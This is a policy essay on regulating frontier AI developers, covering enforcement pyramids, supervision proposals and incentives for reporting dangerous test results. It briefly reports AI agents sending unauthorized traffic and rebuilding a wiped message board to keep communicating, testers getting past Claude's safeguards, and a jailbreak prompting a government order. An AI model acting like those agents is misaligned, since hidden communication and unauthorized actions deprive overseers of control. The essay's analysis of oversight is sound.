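The patient developer in the earlier invented example saves 10 by concealing a fault but expects to lose 27 by doing so. If reporting the fault might lead to a sudden suspension that costs 60, the developer will report it only if it thinks the chance of suspension is below about 28 percent. Without published criteria, it has to guess that chance, and a cautious company will guess high.

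The department could in principle have taken milder steps, such as giving Anthropic a deadline to fix the jailbreak or limiting the models to customers whose identity Anthropic had already checked. The order was written as a partial restriction that left American users alone, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to apply it to only some users. A team of officials who knew the company's systems would probably have realized this before sending the order.

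The senators asked the administration to publish its standards, name the officials responsible, and let companies present technical evidence and appeal. They also warned that customers might switch to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. The senators belong to the opposition party, but some companies shared their complaint about unpredictability. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in June that some people in the industry longed for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden.

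Congress could supply the missing levels. In September Semafor reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan bill, which Cruz said would cover catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Duball reported that by October companies had begun to adopt a new self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out.

### What testers can learn without sanctions

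Britain set up its AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. The equivalent American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Testing is voluntary in both countries, and neither body can fine a developer or stop a release.

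Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers still hadn't let the British institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. In November 2024 the British and American bodies published joint tests of the biological, cyber and software abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also reported that they had usually got around its safeguards. The two agencies were frank about this even though they depended on Anthropic's goodwill, but their report came out four weeks after the model did.

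Government testers later got deeper access. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the British institute unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company is more likely to publicize a collaboration that went well. Still, persuasion should work easily in a case like this, because no developer wants hackers inside its product and the flaws took little work to fix.

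Developers are probably less likely to make a repair voluntarily if it would delay them by months while they are racing competitors. Under voluntary testing, testers also see only the models they are given. They have no right to ask what went wrong in tests they took no part in, so they could not have demanded OpenAI's list of 80 incidents.

Having no power to impose sanctions can help an agency get information, as NASA does from pilots. But pilots report to NASA partly because doing so can earn them a waiver of FAA penalties, and Britain's institute has no equivalent of the FAA behind it. Similarly, INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant changed little until the NRC shut the plant down.

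An agency that can't impose sanctions can still embarrass a company by publishing what it finds. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI may have good reason to keep some results secret, because details of what a model can attack might help attackers. But outsiders then can't tell whether officials found a serious problem and let the release go ahead. CAISI could publish the date of each test, the subjects it covered and whether the developer fixed any problems, without describing the weaknesses themselves.

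### How developers influence the rules

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of possible regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mostly feared that companies would bring about weak regulation or none. Fifteen of them described companies influencing which issues governments discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, one of the mechanisms in Kwak's theory of cultural capture. These counts reflect which channels well-informed people noticed and don't measure how often companies got what they wanted.

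More direct evidence comes from California and New York, where penalties shrank while companies were lobbying. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from much of the industry. SB 53, which followed a year later, limited penalties to $1 million. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. However, companies weren't the only opponents, and both governors had other reasons to worry about driving away an important industry.

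Developers don't always lobby on the same side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposed candidates who wanted stricter state rules, including the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Olson's theory predicts that five firms will find it easy to organize, but they may still want different things.

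In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It may have wanted rivals to bear the costs it was about to bear itself, or hoped to shape rules it expected anyway. It may also have thought the rules were needed. Stigler would suspect that the proposed rules were a barrier against smaller competitors, which can be checked by seeing who would have to pay for each rule.

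Semafor also reported that frontier developers and public advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on the bipartisan bill before its text was public. Including the advocacy groups makes this better than a private negotiation with industry. But a developer with dozens of lawyers and the only detailed knowledge of its own tests can propose exact wording for a definition, and a small change in wording can decide whether a company has to report a failed test. Staff could publish the suggestions they receive with the bill, so that outsiders could see which definitions changed and who asked for the changes.

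## Proposals for supervising frontier developers

In 2025 and 2026, lawyers, think tanks and developers proposed forms of supervision stronger than voluntary testing but less drastic than a sudden export ban. The proposals differ mainly on whether government officials, licensed private companies or a body partly run by the industry should supervise developers. They also differ on how much discretion the supervisors should have.

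### A team of officials for each developer

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence.

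Wills expects companies to volunteer information because candor can earn them lighter oversight. American pollution regulators treated companies with clean records this way. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had access and discretion, and they used that discretion to delay action. A law of this kind would need to give officials deadlines as well as powers.

Keeping a permanent team on one company is expensive, so governments rarely do it outside banking and nuclear power, where accidents do great damage and there are few firms to cover. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. If each of the five leading American developers had a team of 13, the New York Fed's average, a regulator would need 65 people. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), an essay on copying the body that polices American stockbrokers, gives $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring good AI engineers.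 At that rate, the teams would cost $65 million a year, or about 0.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

A permanent team also suits a technology that can become dangerous between releases. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at OpenAI noticed some of its agents' unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Officials who read the logs every week might have asked about it sooner. They might also have missed it, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the meaning of the acid in the air coolers. Each team would need specialists to consult and a duty to send them anything it can't explain.

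Officials could do most of this work remotely. When they need to examine a model's weights, they should do it on the developer's premises, because a second copy at the agency would give thieves another target.

Wills acknowledges that officials may become too deferential, particularly if developers can pay them much more. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. It also lists safeguards against capture, most of which other regulators have tried. An agency could turn them into rules that outsiders can check.

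| Safeguard | Experience elsewhere | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate officials at least every five years | Changing partners reduced favors in Abbink's experiment, but turnover cost the New York Fed's JPMorgan team much of its knowledge | Replace a third of each team every year, with written handovers |
| Make officials wait before joining a developer | The FAA has a two-year bar on representing an airline that the inspector oversaw | Two years, partly paid, so that the agency can still recruit |
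| Examine one issue at several developers | About half of the New York Fed's supervisory work compares several banks | Compare all developers on one subject every quarter |
| Give more than one agency a role | Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners at the same banks | A second agency repeats one examination a year at each developer |
| Hire people who disagree | Segarra lost her job a week after refusing to change a finding, though the New York Fed blamed her performance | Keep every examiner's finding on file, with written reasons if a manager overrules it |

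The rule about keeping findings is the cheapest and probably the most useful. It would work even if a whole team had come to share the developer's outlook, because an auditor could read the findings years later.

### What the ARI blueprint would change

ARI proposes writing much of this into federal law. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would have a standing team of examiners like the Federal Reserve's, and separate evaluators would test its models. The evaluators can discover that a model has crossed a danger threshold without any response from the developer, while the examiners can discover that the developer never ran a test, a gap that Gujarat's audits left open.

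Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, officials could require it of everyone in the next review. In Scholz's game, firms are less likely to cooperate when cooperation costs them more, but the developer that demonstrated the safeguard might well gain from the requirement, because it would already comply while its rivals had to catch up.

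In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's training, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a clear improvement on the 18-day order against Anthropic, because officials would have had to explain the jailbreak to a judge within three days.

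The standard of evidence could be hard to meet before a release, when the model hasn't yet harmed anyone. The NRC's inspector general criticized a similar demand for proof at Davis-Besse. ARI tries to avoid this problem by requiring developers to include conditions for stopping in their own frameworks, so officials need emergency orders only for dangers nobody anticipated.

The blueprint would penalise knowingly false statements, but not "a truthful disclosure alone". It would also protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith. This is sensible if officials can still act on the fault a developer discloses, since Kaplow and Shavell showed that complete amnesty encourages offences. However, ARI would give developers no immunity under state law, so a state that obtained a disclosure could use it in a lawsuit, as California used OpenAI's own reports. Congress could bar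 states from using a prompt self-report as evidence but let them use whatever they found themselves.

The law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and developers would have less reason to be honest as the known end date approached. In the earlier example, the patient developer saves 10 by concealing a fault and expects to lose 27 as a result. In the last period before the law expired, it would conceal a fault if it thought the chance of renewal was below about 37 percent. Congress could prevent this by keeping the penalties for earlier concealment in force after the expiry date.

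The blueprint gives outsiders less access. The public would see the frameworks, test results for released models and a yearly summary. Developers would also report how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change, but most of this reporting would be confidential. Public interest groups would not get the access that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted them to have, but a few outsiders with security clearance could read the filings and tell Congress if officials ignored them.

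### Private overseers and contracts

Some critics oppose having a government regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a single regulator would face pressure from developers and from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, for example, might press for a rule requiring a human lawyer to review an AI's legal work. A regulator can therefore serve an industry it doesn't regulate in ways that harm the public, and the usual safeguards against capture do little to prevent this.

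Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

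With only five developers, revoking one licence might expose two or three of them to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It is too drastic to be a credible threat, like the power to take a television station off the air. Gujarat's audits are stronger evidence against the design, because companies there also chose their own auditors, and the threat of losing certification did little to keep the auditors honest.

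In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. Insurers would therefore have more reason than fee-paid auditors to examine developers closely. But they have few past claims to use in setting premiums, and if a disaster's losses exceeded an insurer's capital, they would fall mostly on other people.

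ARI would allow private examiners only after the government certified that there were enough capable ones. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could depend too heavily on one developer. Eventually the developer would choose one examiner for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, which applies the lesson from Gujarat. A large gap between the two examiners' findings would prompt a review.

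The Trump administration has considered something closer to self-regulation. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration might create an independent regulator to vet models with industry input. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

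In Thomas's detailed proposal for such a body, independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, while a government agency would keep the power to suspend models and impose large fines. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write one. The body would form the middle of an enforcement pyramid, and the agency's powers would give the industry a reason to use it.

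Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on a developer's tests. An agency could then protect officers who report faults by promising not to suspend their licences, as the FAA does for pilots. The licence would also be a credential they could take to another employer if they fell out with their own.

Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight. The Peach Bottom case supports this view, since INPO's criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant.

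Developers could accept outside supervision without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators can't stop anything. They propose a contract under which developers pay supervisors through a common fund and let them block a short, published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. A concern would pass from a named manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

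Rosenbacke and colleagues take as their precedent the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank and could expel those that failed its examinations. But banks needed the clearing house to do business with each other, whereas AI developers don't need to do business with their rivals, so a developer could refuse to sign the contract or decline to renew it when it became inconvenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would eventually need to be backed by law.

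### Flexible standards, fixed procedures

Officials with wide discretion can be unpredictable as well as lenient. Fixed rules are clearer to developers and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves.

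Schuett and colleagues would favor more detailed rules from the start if some of their assumptions proved wrong. They assume officials are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them. That still seems right in December 2026, when developers and regulators disagree about what counts as losing control of a model. They also assume developers can handle uncertainty about what officials want, which looked less safe after the events of June.

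Much of the evidence favors giving officials more discretion over what to investigate than over how to respond to what they find. Gujarat's inspectors did better when they chose their own targets, while Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many faults but were slow to act on them. An agency could therefore set flexible standards for developers while requiring its own staff to meet fixed deadlines, give written reasons and follow published conditions for the most severe sanctions.

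### When the first breach may be irreversible

Step-by-step escalation works only if the agency gets another chance to act. If a model helps someone release a deadly virus, or copies itself beyond anyone's control, a warning letter afterwards is useless. Baldwin and Black made this objection about catastrophic risks in general, and it is the most serious objection to using escalation for frontier AI.

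Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, treats starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption that officials can override for compelling reasons. He applies the presumption even to a company that flouts safety law at a nuclear plant and puts thousands of lives at risk. The override only partly answers the objection, because he doesn't define a compelling reason and opposes deciding in advance which offences belong at which level. An official who has to find compelling reasons in the week before a release, while the developer's engineers argue that there are none, will probably wait to use stronger measures.

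A regulator would do better to deal with the danger and the developer's conduct separately. The FAA did this after the door-plug accident, when it grounded the aircraft at once and addressed Boeing's conduct over the following months. An AI agency could hold back any model whose test results exceed a published danger threshold, however cooperative the developer has been. It would use the enforcement pyramid to decide everything else, such as fines, extra delays and how often to check the developer's work.

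A hold costs the developer money whatever the agency calls it, and Tepco's "latent fear" of a shutdown shows how that can discourage honesty. The agency should therefore lift the hold as soon as the repair works. It should also keep the list of triggers short. If 99 alarms in 100 were false and each delayed a developer by two weeks while it was racing competitors, developers would soon design tests that never raised an alarm.

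Even an immediate hold comes too late if the harm happens during training or internal use and officials hear about it afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent it beforehand. Developers should need advance permission for a few steps, such as giving a new model's agents access to the open internet. This requirement is licensing rather than responsive regulation, and the presumption in favor of persuasion shouldn't apply to it.

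A developer may also be honest and willing but unable to fix the problem. Braithwaite thinks incompetence is perhaps the most common reason that persuasion and penalties both fail, and then the agency has to stop the company from operating. In AI, nobody in the field may know how to fix the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A larger fine would not have given anyone the knowledge to prevent this. The agency would have to restrict such a model until someone found a fix, and a good record of cooperation would be no reason to lift the restriction sooner.

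### Three responses to a dangerous test result

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A week before a release, a developer's test finds that the new model can guide an amateur through a step in making a biological weapon that normally takes an expert. The law holds any model with such a result until outside evaluators have tested a repaired version. The agency also uses this pyramid:

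| Level | Trigger | Response | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair plan | Report within 3 days of the result | No penalty; the agency and developer agree on a repair date | The repaired model passes |
| 2. Formal finding | Late report or missed repair date | One day's delay to the next release for each day late, up to 30 | Six months of accurate reports |
| 3. Outside investigation | Concealment, or two formal findings in a year | 90 days' delay to the next release; the developer pays for investigators | A year of accurate reports, with officials repeating every second test |
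| 4. Ban on new releases | Obstructing investigators, or a second concealment within three years | Existing models stay in service if they are safe | Investigators confirm that the company has replaced the controls that failed |
| 5. Loss of licence | Defying a ban, or being unable to control a dangerous model | The company stops training frontier models | A new application after two years |

Officials have 14 days to act on each trigger. If they miss the deadline, the case goes to the head of the agency, who must escalate it or sign a written reason for waiting. The developer can appeal to a court, but the hold stays in place while the judge decides.

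Baldwin and Black warn that moving back down an enforcement pyramid can be difficult, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on. Written conditions for moving down help, because a developer can meet them without first repairing that relationship.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the repair costs the developer ten days of sales whenever it happens.

If the developer reports the result the next day, officials hold the release, evaluators confirm the result, and the repaired model comes out ten days late. The developer pays no fine and stays at the base of the pyramid.

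In the late-report case, the developer releases the model on schedule and reports the result 20 days after the test, 17 days past the deadline. Officials take the model out of service for the ten-day repair and delay the next release by 17 days, so the developer loses 27 days in total.

In the **concealment** case, the developer doesn't report its test result, and an employee tells the agency three months later. Officials keep the employee's name from the developer, unlike the Japanese officials who gave Tepco the name of its informant. Evaluators run the same test on the public model so that officials can withdraw it based on their own result. Officials then ask every developer for all its recent biological tests and compare the answers with the logs that the law requires companies to keep. The developer is delayed ten days by the repair, and its next release is delayed by another 90.

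A developer is delayed ten days if it reports promptly and 100 days if its concealment is exposed, so it does better to report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. Once the report is 17 days late, reporting is better only if that chance is above 27 percent. Capping the extra delay for lateness at a lower level would encourage more late reports but would weaken the deadline.

The result therefore depends heavily on how likely employees are to report the test. If six people know about it and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 26 percent. The developer then does best to report promptly, and reporting about two weeks late is still better than staying silent.

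Rewards for whistleblowers could raise that chance. Braithwaite recommends letting whistleblowers prosecute a company themselves and keep a quarter of the penalty. England once paid informers half, and abusive prosecutions discredited the practice. An agency supervising AI developers could run the prosecution itself and pay only employees who come forward before the developer does, so that managers who learn of a fault have a reason to report it first.

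The starting point of the three days also matters. If they began when managers understood the result, a developer could postpone the deadline by not looking at it. But if they began at the first sign of trouble, OpenAI would have been about two months late in reporting traffic whose importance its engineers hadn't recognized. For tests that the law requires, the agency could start counting when the result appears in the logs. For unexpected problems, it could start when someone at the company recognizes the problem, and ask the company to show when that was.

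### An international agency with no licence to withdraw

An international agency probably couldn't use the upper levels of this pyramid. Governments issue licences, impose fines and control what companies sell in their markets, and they are unlikely to hand those powers over. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many people suggest as a model, can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't close a plant.

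Braithwaite considered a similar problem in developing countries, whose regulators are often too weak to threaten a large company. He suggests that these regulators escalate by enlisting more partners. A regulator first relies on the firm to regulate itself. If that fails, it brings in two other organizations, such as a professional body and a campaign group, and then two more if necessary. In research with Peter Drahos, he found that global accounting firms did more than national regulators to police corporate fraud and accounting standards in developing economies.

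An international AI agency could follow the same approach:

1. Ask the developer privately to explain a fault.
2. Take the unanswered questions to outside evaluators and the developer's national regulator.
3. Tell insurers, investors and large customers that the developer hasn't answered.
4. Ask member states to restrict the model in their own markets.
5. Ask the states that control advanced chips to stop supplying the developer.

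The agency could take the first three steps itself, as long as its members let it share what it knows. Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that several independent sources of pressure, such as insurance premiums and customers' purchasing rules, make capture less of a problem. A developer would have to win over all of them. But some of these partners profit from the developer's speed, and investors who have bet on the next model may not want to hear about its faults. The agency would do better to get their commitments in advance, for example through insurance policies whose premiums rise if a developer refuses an inspection.

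Steps four and five depend entirely on member states, as do the agency's budget and its inspectors' right to enter a developer's offices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving the newest AI chips only to states that take part in a frontier regulation scheme. Withholding chips would be a powerful sanction, but a few governments would control it. All five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates are based in the United States, so it could block inspections of all of them.

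Other states would still have some influence. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and Braithwaite notes that a weak organization can sometimes enlist one powerful government against another. The European market may be valuable enough for the EU to influence an American developer that sells its models, but the EU would have much less influence over one that kept its best model for internal research.

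National regulators could also agree to accept each other's tests. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition among bodies such as the AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, beginning with a voluntary pilot. If one regulator kept ignoring a developer's faults, the international agency could advise the others to stop accepting that regulator's approvals. The developer would then need separate tests in each market, which would be slow and expensive but much milder than a ban. Governments should agree on this procedure before a case arises, because it will be easier to accept while nobody knows whose developer it will affect first.
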